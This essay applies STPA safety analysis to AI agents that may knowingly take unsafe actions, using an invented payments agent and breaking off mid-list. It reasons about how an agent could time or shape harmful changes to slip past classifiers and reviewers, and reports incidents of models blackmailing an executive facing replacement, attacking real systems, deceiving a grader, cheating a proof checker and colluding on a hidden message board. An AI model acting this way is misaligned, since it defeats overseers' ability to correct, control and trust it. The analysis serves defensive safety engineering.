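Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports data on two safeguards tested on the same commands. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands and the classifier caught 937. The classifier alone caught 800, and the testers alone caught 6. That leaves 110 that both missed, close to the roughly 100 expected if their misses were independent, but nobody had chosen the commands to get past both safeguards.

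In the same study, the testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An agent that knew this could save its harmful change for late in a long session, whereas a random error would not be timed this way.

### When the agent knows only part of the defence

A real agent would probably have only partial knowledge of the safeguards. The payments agent can run the automated tests before it submits a change, and may have written some of them, but it has to guess what the reviewer will notice. The table continues the invented example with two changes that pass both safeguards.

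| What the agent knows | Changes it chooses from | Chance of passing both safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Which changes pass the tests | 50 | 40 in 1,000 |
| Which changes the reviewer misses | 40 | 50 in 1,000 |
| A shortlist that includes the right two | 20 | 100 in 1,000 |
| Exactly which changes pass both | 2 | Certain |

An agent that knows only the tests is 20 times as likely as a random error to get past the safeguards. The reviewer still stops 96 per cent of its attempts, so the safeguards are still useful, but the part the agent cannot predict becomes more important. The company could keep some tests where the agent cannot read or run them, or choose the reviewer at random.

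The chance of success also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. With unlimited attempts, an agent with the shortlist of 20 would need seven on average to succeed. If the company suspended it after three refusals, its chance of success would be about 28 per cent. Claude Code similarly hands the decision to a person after three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session. It also gives the agent a reason for each refusal, which helps a well-meaning agent find a safer method but could teach a knowing one what to avoid.

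The company's priorities for repair also change. Suppose it can either halve the number of changes that the tests miss, from 50 to 25, or fix the two gaps that the tests and the reviewer share. The two options differ little against random errors, since only 2 in 1,000 get through anyway. Halving the misses doesn't stop an agent that knows the gaps if the same two changes still pass, but closing the shared gaps removes every option it had among the 1,000.

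Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend choosing safeguards with complementary weaknesses and measuring how well each one works against each type of attack, instead of its average performance. Anthropic sees auto mode and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning as complementary. The classifier may block an action even if the agent conceals its reasoning, and monitoring may reveal an agent's purpose when its actions look harmless. But an agent that writes code can always produce a change that was not among the company's 1,000 examples, so the company cannot prove that the two safeguards have no weakness in common.

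### What the added analysis costs

Modeling intent takes more of the analyst's time, because every unsafe control action of a learned controller needs at least one more scenario. Published figures for this time cover only whole analyses. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Adding scenarios about intent would take a fraction of that effort, because the analyst has already built the control structure and listed the commands. Many of these scenarios would lead to the same few constraints, such as denying the controller access to the settings of its own checks.

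The constraints are likely to be a greater burden than the analysis, because every check sometimes stops harmless work, and a stricter check stops more of it. Auto mode's fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager ones. A slower second stage, which reconsiders what the first has flagged, reduced the share wrongly flagged to 0.4 per cent but raised the share missed to 17 per cent. A company worried about an agent that knowingly oversteps its limits might prefer the first stage alone, but it would then interrupt harmless work about 20 times as often.

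Restrictions can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. If the audit log fails and the payments agent must wait an hour for permission to deploy the repair, the delay is an unsafe control action. An emergency fix for double charges might require a short pause in logging, which the audit-log check would reject. The company needs a way to make exceptions, and only a person must be able to grant them, because an agent could knowingly misuse that power.

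Asking people to approve more of the agent's actions is a poor response to the risk. Anthropic found that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and the testers' performance declined as the requests accumulated. Extra requests could make the engineer less likely to notice the one that matters. Confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment, avoids the repeated requests, but someone has to configure it for each new task, and work that needs a network connection breaks the isolation.

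An outside check can save time if it replaces something slower. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. This is weak evidence about other companies, because the figure comes from the product's developer and customers who chose to adopt auto mode may differ from those who did not. It does show that a check outside the agent does not have to make the agent less useful. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and a change to the payments service is one of these.

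Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy and usefulness in exchange for stronger guarantees, and think that some high-stakes settings may be unsuitable for agents altogether. If the agent is harmless, the company gives up that autonomy and usefulness to prevent something that would never have happened. STPA can include this sacrifice in the analysis. Mylius, for example, counts lost research productivity as a loss, so an analyst can trace it to an overcautious shutdown, just as they can trace stolen code to a late one.

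Constraints that cost more need more justification. Withholding the agent's permission to edit the audit-log check costs the company almost nothing, so the mere possibility that the agent would knowingly choose the unsafe action is reason enough to do it. Requiring a second independent reviewer for every change, or banning the agent from touching payments code, would cost a great deal. Before adopting either, the company needs some idea of how likely its agent is to choose the unsafe action.

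## Whether present models choose unsafe actions for ends of their own

Reports of misaligned or "rogue" agents group together quite different kinds of behaviour, and a company has to separate them to estimate how its own agent will behave.

Some unsafe actions are mistakes that the agent would not have made if it had known the facts. For example, a payments agent might remove the audit log because it wrongly believes a second log is still recording. Other agents know the facts and use forbidden means to finish an assigned task, such as removing the log to close a ticket. An agent may also have an unassigned objective, an end that is not part of any task. For example, the payments agent might remove the log during many kinds of jobs because its choices tend to keep its earlier changes from being traced.

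STPA already treats an agent's mistakes as flaws in the process model, so they are no reason to list the agent as a threat source. An agent's use of forbidden means to complete a task is a limited reason, because the danger is greatest when the task is hard and a rule makes it harder to complete. The analyst can look for such tasks, and the company can change them. An objective that nobody assigned could affect any command, even in easy tasks, so the analyst would have to consider everything the agent can access.

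### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company and was instructed to promote American competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive with different priorities planned to replace it that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96 per cent of runs.

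Anthropic also varied the pressures on the models. The models almost never did harm when they faced neither a conflict over goals nor replacement. When there was a conflict, the harm served a goal from the model's instructions, so it is evidence that these models used forbidden means to pursue assigned goals. Some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but no conflict over goals. This looks more like an unassigned objective of staying in operation, but a model that is switched off cannot do its assigned work either, so the blackmail could also have served an assigned goal.

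*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". Anthropic also said that it knew of no such case in real use.

Later Claude models did much better on tests of this type, at least after suitable training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits. A good score on a well-known test may therefore show only that the developer trained for it.

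### Claude models that entered real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests required the agents to break into another machine and find a secret on it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the environment.

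| Model | Runs | What it concluded about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It was real | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It might be real, then that it was simulated | Released harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems |
| An internal research model | 1 | It was simulated, then that it was real | Stopped |

The models were all pursuing the assigned task, and Anthropic saw no evidence that they had goals of their own. The research model acted by mistake, since it stopped when it learned the truth. By then it had already compromised a company's application.

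Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to classify. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but continued. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the exercise, which would make the action a mistake about what the exercise allowed. But Anthropic's account of the individual runs gives this explanation for only two of the four. The other two may be cases of using forbidden means.

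Mythos 5 had a false belief, but it also had evidence against it. Early in the run it wrote that releasing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. An analyst who recorded only an incorrect process model would recommend clearer feedback, which might have helped, but Mythos 5 had already explained away genuine feedback in a way that let it continue. The company would also need a barrier that did not depend on what Mythos 5 concluded, such as a test environment with no route to the internet.

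Anthropic warns against concluding from the table that newer models behave better, because each model faced a different task. The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic later found one more incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It dated from January 2026, and the model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### OpenAI's agents and the impossible tasks

The OpenAI incident was much larger, and the agents knew more about what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents in a cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

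OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI control, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

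Each agent received instructions to exploit one specific weakness in a program, with a warning that other approaches would fail. In many tasks, that weakness was impossible to exploit. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer without doing the work. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way, so they set out to deceive it.

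METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
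| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These reasons mostly suggest that the agents used forbidden means to reach an assigned goal. They were trying to pass a test, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside its scope. One noted the problem and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Accurate information about the task's limits would not have stopped this agent, because it already had that information.

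The agents were wrong about the scorer, though. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the answer, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting it. They carried out the attack because this false belief made it seem useful and because they were willing to break the rules. An analyst who put the case under a single heading would miss one of these causes.

It is also debatable whether passing the test was the assigned task. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit a program, and they worked for days on appearing to have done so. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. The agents may therefore have learned to pursue a high score for its own sake. Nobody intended to give them that objective, which leads to the same choices as the assigned task until the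 task becomes impossible.

Some agents departed further from their instructions by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might give the others useful information. OpenAI describes agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials for the group, one of which observed that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This behaviour is the closest the incident comes to an unassigned objective. However, many of the volunteers believed they had already been disqualified, so they had little to lose, and the group's purpose was still to pass the tests its members had been given. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

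This means an agent at the payments company may be under pressures that its own ticket doesn't show. An agent with an easy job might disable the log because another agent asked for help with a hard one. The analyst therefore needs to include messages between agents in the control structure, even if the company never meant the agents to communicate.

Some agents left the board because they thought the activity was unethical, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried, so a company should not count on its other agents to report a rogue one.

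A weakness of METR's account of the motives is that it relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse transcripts that were too long for people to read. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were instances of this model. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. They did not have time to check the classifications of motives in detail, so the counts are approximate.

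### Cheating that spreads

The OpenAI incident does not show how much the agents corrupted one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have done more to bring together agents already inclined to cheat, and give them an excuse, than to corrupt honest ones.

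An experimenter could separate these possibilities by starting with agents that behave well alone and showing only some of them a teammate cheating successfully. If the agents that saw the cheating then cheated more than the others, the example would be the cause.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how a cheat spread to agents that were not looking for one. The agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures, and one found a way to make the checker accept a conjecture it had not proved. The platform stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the false proofs while looking for good methods. The agents soon had "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems. Their instructions prohibited cheating, so a missing rule does not fully explain the failure.

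This is evidence of forbidden means, since some agents cheated at a task that people had set them. It also suggests that an agent's conduct can depend on what it sees other agents do, although most of the 100 agents did not cheat. If an agent at the payments company leaves the log intact when tested alone, it may not do so after seeing another agent's shortcut pass review. An analyst who lists the agent as a threat source should therefore record what it can learn from other agents, as well as what it can access.

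### What newer models do when they may be under test

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in controlled tests the model was less prone than its predecessors to leave its sandbox.

The behaviour that improved is about the most relevant one to measure for the payments agent. But a count of escapes does not show whether a model misunderstood the limits or ignored them.

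Records of ordinary use suggest that worrying actions are rare. When Anthropic monitored an earlier version, Mythos 5.1, it found actions of concern in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (individual model responses). In these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task and did not pursue an independent goal. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. At a rate just under 0.01 per cent, a payments agent that produced 2,000 completions a day would take an action of concern about once every five days. The figure does not include any actions that the monitoring missed.

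Deliberate violations have occurred at more than one developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and The Decoder reports that it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. A deliberate violation is not a simple mistake, but an agent may hide its actions either to get a task accepted or to protect an objective it was not assigned.

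Good test results can be much weaker evidence of safety when a model suspects it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra's remarks about being evaluated suggest that it suspected this.

Suppose the payments company runs 300 tests and its agent never disables the log. If the agent behaves the same way at work, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. But suppose the agent says in 270 of the runs that it might be in a test. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't say this, and 30 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent.

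The calculation is pessimistic because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and may behave well for other reasons. It is also optimistic, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and the agent might have done so in some of the 30 runs in which it did not mention a test.

Some older evidence links a model's belief about whether it is being tested to its behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The experimenters did not assign these beliefs, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

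Suspecting a test can also make a model more dangerous. Mythos 5 released harmful software on the real internet because it had decided that the internet was simulated. A payments agent that made the same mistake might disable the real service's log, believing that no customer's money was at stake. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model that often suspects a test will behave well. Its behaviour depends on whether it expects someone to judge its conduct or thinks its actions have no consequences.

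### What sceptics object to

The best-known criticism of this research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute. They compare the research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers who wanted to find language read too much into a few striking exchanges. They argue that research on AI scheming relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks proper controls and has no strong theory of what it is measuring. They also object to describing a model's output as though it came from human desires and plans.

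Several of these objections apply to the blackmail scenario. It gave the model a threat, a secret and very little time, and almost any reader would guess what was supposed to happen next. A model trained on human writing might produce the blackmail because it fits the story. If so, the 96 per cent rate is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in an office where nobody has written the emails to set up that story.

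Staged tests do not show how often the behaviour occurs in use, but defenders of the experiments can still give two sound reasons to build safeguards. A test for rare behaviour has to create the conditions for it, as a crash test does, and it matters little to a victim whether a model sent the threat to carry out a plan or to continue a story.

The complaint about contrived scenarios only partly applies to the incidents of 2026. Agents set up a message board and attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had scripted, and they damaged real systems. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes a separate British evaluation in which agents also took unauthorised actions online.

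Even so, the conditions of these incidents were unusual. The developers had told the agents to break into something and had turned off many of the usual safeguards. In OpenAI's case, many tasks also could not be done as instructed. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. An agent that maintains a payments service under normal safeguards is therefore probably much less likely to behave this way than these incidents alone suggest.

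The objection that the evidence is anecdotal also applies less well to METR's investigation, which drew on about 1,300 transcripts. But an incident is not a controlled experiment, and the objection still partly applies to motives inferred from written reasoning, including those in METR's table of reasons. A model may write a sentence such as "this helps my peers" alongside an action without that reason having caused the action.

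Mentalistic language is easier to avoid than the critics' examples might suggest. The statement that an agent "wants" a high score can be replaced by the claim that it will choose whichever action raises the score, even when the task, the rules and the available tools change. Researchers can test that claim without deciding whether the agent has desires, and its definition of an objective matches the one an analyst needs for a loss scenario. (Whether STPA has room for the word "intent" is a separate question about the method.)

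### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most published tests record how often a model does something harmful. To find out why the model does it, an experimenter has to change one possible cause at a time and see whether the harmful action disappears. The most useful cause to change is the assigned goal, with the model's information kept the same.

At the payments company, the experimenter could put the agent in a realistic copy of the service and truthfully tell it that there is only one log. In half the runs, its target would be to close tickets quickly, and in the other half, to keep complete records. The tools, documents and code would be the same in every run. An agent that disables the log to meet its target should do so only in the first half.

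| Change to the test | Mistaken agent | Agent that uses forbidden means | Agent with an unassigned objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| State clearly that there is only one log | Leaves the log alone | Still disables it | Still disables it |
| Replace the target for tickets with one for complete records | May still disable it by accident | Protects it | Disables it whenever this serves the objective |
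| Offer an approved way to meet the target | May still disable it by accident | Mostly uses the approved way | Disables it whenever this serves the objective |

Suppose the agent disables the log in 40 of 500 runs when given the target for tickets, and in 3 of 500 when given the target for complete records. The ticket target would then account for most of the cases, and the company could reduce their number by changing it. The three cases under the records target would need individual study, because they might be mistakes or might have something in common that no assigned task explains.

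An objective of scoring well would be harder to detect this way, because the agent would pursue whichever target the experimenter set. It would look like an agent that merely uses forbidden means to reach its assigned target. The experimenter would have to keep the task the same and vary the scoring, for example by telling the agent in some runs that a program will grade its work and in others that its work won't be graded. If the agent cheats only when it expects a grade, the score matters more to it than the task.

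OpenAI's plan to reward models during training for reporting a broken or impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely could provide a similar test. If agents broke into other systems mainly because they had no acceptable way to give up, the break-ins should become rare once stopping is rewarded. If agents kept collecting credentials even when their tasks were solvable or they were allowed to stop, that would be much better evidence of an unassigned objective than anything in the July incident.

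In all these experiments, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Varying how much the agent suspects a test can help, for instance by comparing runs with obvious signs of a test to runs built from the company's own past tickets. Researchers need more than the model's written reasoning to judge whether this has worked. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how models may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. If they do become harder to audit, a company will learn less from each test that finds no unsafe action.

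The payments company could run the comparison of targets itself before giving the agent the Deploy Change command, and again whenever the supplier updates the model. It can estimate the risk that the agent will use forbidden means fairly directly, because it knows which targets it sets and which rules make them harder to meet. But the company cannot list every objective the agent might have acquired in training, so a clean result applies only to the objectives and conditions it tested.

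## Whether an adversarial controller fits the concepts of the method

A company could find that its payments agent sometimes knowingly disables the audit log and still doubt that STPA-Sec is the right method for analysing it. Engineers developed the method for controllers such as pilots, brake software and organisations, which mostly work toward their assigned goals. If its concepts cannot describe a controller that works against those goals, an analyst who includes one in the model will get muddled results and may do better with another method.

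### A controller that breaks the constraint it should enforce

Leveson and Thomas write, "The controller enforces constraints on the behavior of the system." Their example is air traffic control, which limits when and where airlines fly because too many aircraft would otherwise try to land at Chicago or Heathrow at 5 pm. On this description, an agent that sets out to disable the log looks less like a controller than like something a controller should restrain.

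However, the sentence states a controller's purpose, not how every controller behaves. Leveson and Thomas write that an *effective* control structure enforces constraints, which allows for ineffective ones, and they do not assume that anything on the diagram will obey. They also write that controllers always give commands to achieve a goal. An agent that removes the log to close tickets faster fits that description better than one that removes it by accident.

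A controller can also do harm by achieving its goal. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device violated the ferry operator's constraint by enforcing the rental company's.

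Leveson and Thomas also expect people in a system to have interests of their own. They list "individual self-interest", law, insurance and culture as means of controlling behaviour, and say that designers can partly control what people do through incentives. Incentives would be of little use if every controller already shared the designers' goals.

The method's concept of a controller therefore allows for a hostile one. But the objection does expose an ambiguity, because analysts list each controller's responsibilities and readers may mistake these for its actual goals. The payments agent might be responsible for keeping the service working and auditable, while its choices tend to maximise the number of closed tickets. The analyst should record that responsibility and that tendency separately.

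### An objective that nobody specified

The Handbook's causes of an inadequate control algorithm mostly concern a "specified" algorithm, and nobody specified the payments agent's objective. The Handbook also applies this heading to people, whose decisions depend on training, procedures and past experience, and nobody specified a pilot's judgement either. But its example for a human controller also involves a gap in a specification. A crew leaves a faulty brake controller on because the operating procedures did not tell them to switch it off.

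John Thomas, the Handbook's co-author, has since developed a more formal way to find loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts them into four classes by where the control loop goes wrong.

| Class | What goes wrong | At the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller's input correctly shows the dangerous context, but the controller gives the command | The agent's status page shows that payments are running, and the agent deploys the change that disables the log |
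| 2 | The context is real, but the input does not show it | The status page wrongly shows that payments have stopped |
| 3 | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | The deployment system releases an old change from a queue |
| 4 | The process does not receive the command but behaves as if it had | The log's disk fills up and recording stops |

Class 1 can include an agent that knows the facts and acts unsafely anyway. The analyst assumes that the input was correct and the command unsafe, then asks why the controller would make that decision. Thomas suggests asking people who know the system, which took less than 15 minutes in one real project. For a more rigorous answer, the analyst can go through the parts of a generic controller: its responsibilities, decision-making, beliefs, interpretation of inputs, current mode and other inputs.

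Thomas includes "desired end states" under responsibilities. These can be fixed in the design, supplied by another controller during operation, or adaptive, meaning that the controller develops and changes them as needed. The adaptive kind fairly describes the OpenAI agents that dropped their own tasks to gather credentials for a group. An objective acquired in training fits less well, since no designer chose it, no other controller supplied it during operation, and the agent may never change it. The analyst would have to add a "learned" kind, which is a small change because the category already covers what a controller is trying to bring about.

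Thomas is right that the four classes were already in the Handbook, but this is less true of the motive. Leveson and Thomas mention a controller that receives correct feedback and misinterprets or ignores it. But they list this as a flaw in the process model, and their reasons for ignoring feedback are innocent, such as the controller being switched off or busy with another task. An analyst who used only the Handbook could therefore record the payments agent's choice as a false belief.

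Class 1 also covers more than intentional action. It includes an agent that sees the correct status page but misreads it. It also includes an agent that reads the page correctly but trusts a forged note saying that the company has approved a pause in logging, because Thomas requires only one input to be correct and allows others to conflict with it. The analyst still has to separate mistakes, deception and knowing choices within the class.

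The order of Thomas's steps gives some support to the view that the source of an unsafe action does not matter. To illustrate Class 1, he imagines the Mars Polar Lander's computer shutting down the engines even though the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air. The analyst can propose a mechanical interlock that prevents shutdown before landing, or a software rule that requires an active landing signal, before anyone works out why the computer acted this way. In an earlier tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), Thomas has analysts develop more detailed scenarios only if they have not found a solution. The payments company could therefore adopt its audit-log check before discussing the agent's objective, and then consider the objective for dangers that no such check covers.

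Thomas lists 14 applications of the approach, in fields such as nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation and software, and reports that it found overlooked scenarios every time. This is his own assessment of an approach he developed, and none of the systems he names is a language-model agent. The applications suggest that engineers can use the classes on complex systems, but not that they will find learned objectives with them. The approach also has more rules than the old one and takes longer to teach.

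The objection about specification is thus correct about the Handbook's wording, but changing the definition would answer it. The heading "inadequate control algorithm" should cover algorithms learned in training as well as those written by people.

### An adversary with no second party

Every adversary prompt in the Handbook concerns someone who acts on the control loop from outside it. Khan (2019), a presentation from a cybersecurity group at MIT, also treats the attacker as an outsider when applying STPA-Sec to a fire sprinkler. The unsafe control action is starting the sprinkler too late after the controller detects smoke. An attacker causes this by injecting malicious feedback that makes the controller's process model false. One of the new requirements is a fire extinguisher that does not depend on the controller.

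If an adversary must be a second party, the payments agent cannot be an adversary in its own loop. An analyst could reply that human insiders raise the same problem and that people have already analysed them with methods derived from STPA. The most useful precedent is Howard's (2019) doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*. It adds a step to STPA in which the analyst describes the intent, access, information and likely actions of particular adversaries.

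Howard tries this on an imaginary network of smart electricity meters. One adversary is a customer who alters the readings to reduce a bill. Another is a billing system administrator, bribed or blackmailed by an outsider, who changes the system so that all its messages to the meters carry malware. Howard derives two requirements: a second member of staff must confirm every change, and the system must log changes where its administrators lack the privileges to alter them. The payments company could use both requirements for its agent.

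Howard's concepts fit the insider less well than his requirements do. He suggests that an analyst can regard an adversary as a malicious environment, but he defines an adversary as an "unauthorised party", and the insider, an administrator, is authorised. The administrator is also missing from the control diagram, which shows only the billing system, the meters and the electricity supply, so in effect the insider acts on the billing system from outside the model.

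The payments agent is already on its company's diagram, so an analyst who copied Howard's approach exactly would have to include it twice, as a controller and as part of the environment. It would be simpler to draw Howard's administrator as a controller above the billing system, with the command Modify Billing System. The entry "the administrator makes a modification that adds malware to messages" would then be an ordinary unsafe control action, and the analyst could ask why the administrator might choose it.

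Other security extensions also assume an attacker separate from the controller. The trees that Altawairqi and Maarek propose are used to find ways to tamper with the loop, but a controller that prefers the unsafe command can issue it without tampering. Yun (2025), in *A Structured STPA-STRIDE Based Security Threat Modeling Framework*, combines STPA with STRIDE, a widely used list of threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Yun applies the combination to a vehicle's control unit and argues that STPA-Sec is hard to use in practice partly because it fits poorly with established security frameworks.

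STRIDE would help an analyst classify some of what the payments agent does. Removing the log is tampering, and it makes repudiation easier because nobody can later prove who did what. But the agent uses its own identity and a permission the company gave it, so an analyst who looks for impostors or stolen privileges would find neither. The STRIDE categories do not prompt the analyst to consider an authorised controller as the source of the harm.

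The objection therefore points to a gap in the prompts rather than a limit of the method. The prompts supplement a general search for causes, which does not require a second party. Adding one question about the controller's own choice would fill the gap.

### Intent without a mind

Calling an unsafe control action intentional seems to attribute a mind to a statistical model. A critic could say that the payments agent produces likely text, some of which happens to be a deployment command, and that an analyst who writes "it chose this to close tickets" is inventing a motive.

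STPA analysts already describe machines in mental terms. Leveson and Thomas say that an aircraft's brake controller "incorrectly believes" that the aircraft is in the air, and nobody takes them to mean that it is conscious. Engineers can find that belief in the controller's software as a variable with a value, but the payments agent may have no single variable for "payments are running", and probably has none for its objective. The critic's argument therefore applies to the agent's process model as much as to its intent, and anyone who fully accepts it would also have to stop attributing mistakes to the agent.

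A definition based on behaviour avoids the problem. Let O be an outcome, such as closing more tickets. The company tests how much the agent's choice of a command depends on whether the command produces O:

D = P(command | it produces O) − P(command | it does not produce O)

The unsafe condition and the agent's information about it must be the same in both sets of tests. For example, the company could build two copies of the payments service, one in which logging slows the agent down and one in which it does not. If the agent disables the log in 12 per cent of runs in the first copy and 1 per cent in the second, D is 11 percentage points. If D stays well above zero across many kinds of ticket, the analyst can say that the command serves the objective of closing tickets.

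The analyst also needs evidence that the agent has the relevant facts, and this too can come from behaviour. If the agent consistently schedules risky maintenance for times when no payments are running, its choices depend on whether payments are running, so it represents that condition in the sense that matters here. If it then disables the log while payments are running, ignorance is a poor explanation.

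This definition also covers a thermostat, which turns on the heating when doing so warms the room. This is harmless because an analyst can read the thermostat's rule and doesn't need to infer its objective. A more serious weakness is that different objectives can produce the same test results. An agent that disables the log to close tickets may be pursuing closed tickets, speed or user approval, and these objectives could lead to different actions elsewhere. The analyst should record every objective that fits the results, not just the most plausible one.

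The definition does not imply malice either. Howard's second case study, on a fleet of drones, includes "unintentional adversaries" alongside nation states and activists, so an analysis built around adversaries can include some that mean no harm. This objection is a good reason to define intent by behaviour, but not to leave the scenario out.

### The blame that ends an inquiry

Leveson and Thomas want analysts to look beyond the person who made the last mistake. They describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although pilots did not break the same pedals in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight downward pitch of an aircraft coming to a stop, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The best solution was to change the software to give them this feedback, rather than punish the pilots, retrain them or buy stronger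 pedals.

An analyst who concludes that "the agent wanted to close tickets" could end the inquiry there, as could one who concludes that "the pilot made an error". Having found a culprit, the analyst might not ask who set the target or why the agent could reach the log.

Work on human controllers offers a better model. France (2017), in an MIT master's thesis, argues that STPA gives analysts too little help in understanding human behaviour. Her extension, STPA-Engineering for Humans, guides them to examine how an operator chooses an action and why an unsafe one may seem appropriate in the circumstances. She uses it to compare how four versions of an automated parking system, with different levels of automation, affect the driver's behaviour.

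*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) uses the same extension to study how the pilots of Air France flight 447 controlled the aircraft's pitch during the stall. Ice had blocked a speed probe, the autopilot had switched itself off, and the flight controls had changed to a mode without protection against stalling. An analyst who records these conditions, and not only that the pilots flew badly, can look for ways to improve the cockpit and the automation as well as the pilots.

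The payments company could likewise treat its tests of the agent under different targets as a comparison of job designs. If the agent leaves the log alone once it has another target or an approved way to pause logging, the job's design explains much of why it interfered with the log before.

In France's approach, the analyst looks for circumstances that make an unsafe action understandable, which is somewhat like FRAM's assumption that people are doing their best. If the agent disables the log in every version of the job, an analyst who keeps looking for such circumstances will miss the more important fact that the agent's choices favour having no log.

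The analyst would then have to examine how the agent acquired that objective, and Thomas's approach needs an addition to cover this. He tells analysts that finding a false belief is usually not enough, because they must also find out why it arose. The same should apply to an objective. But he ends the analysis of a Class 1 scenario at the controller's boundary, once the analyst has identified the inputs that would lead to the command. Training is not an input the agent receives while it works, so an analyst who followed this rule strictly would stop at the objective.

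To go further, the analyst can draw another control loop, in which the developer controls the training and release of the model. The feedback in this loop comes from tests. The new loop, together with the company's own decisions, gives the analyst more unsafe control actions to examine:

- The developer rewards the model for closing tickets when no test penalises it for removing safeguards.
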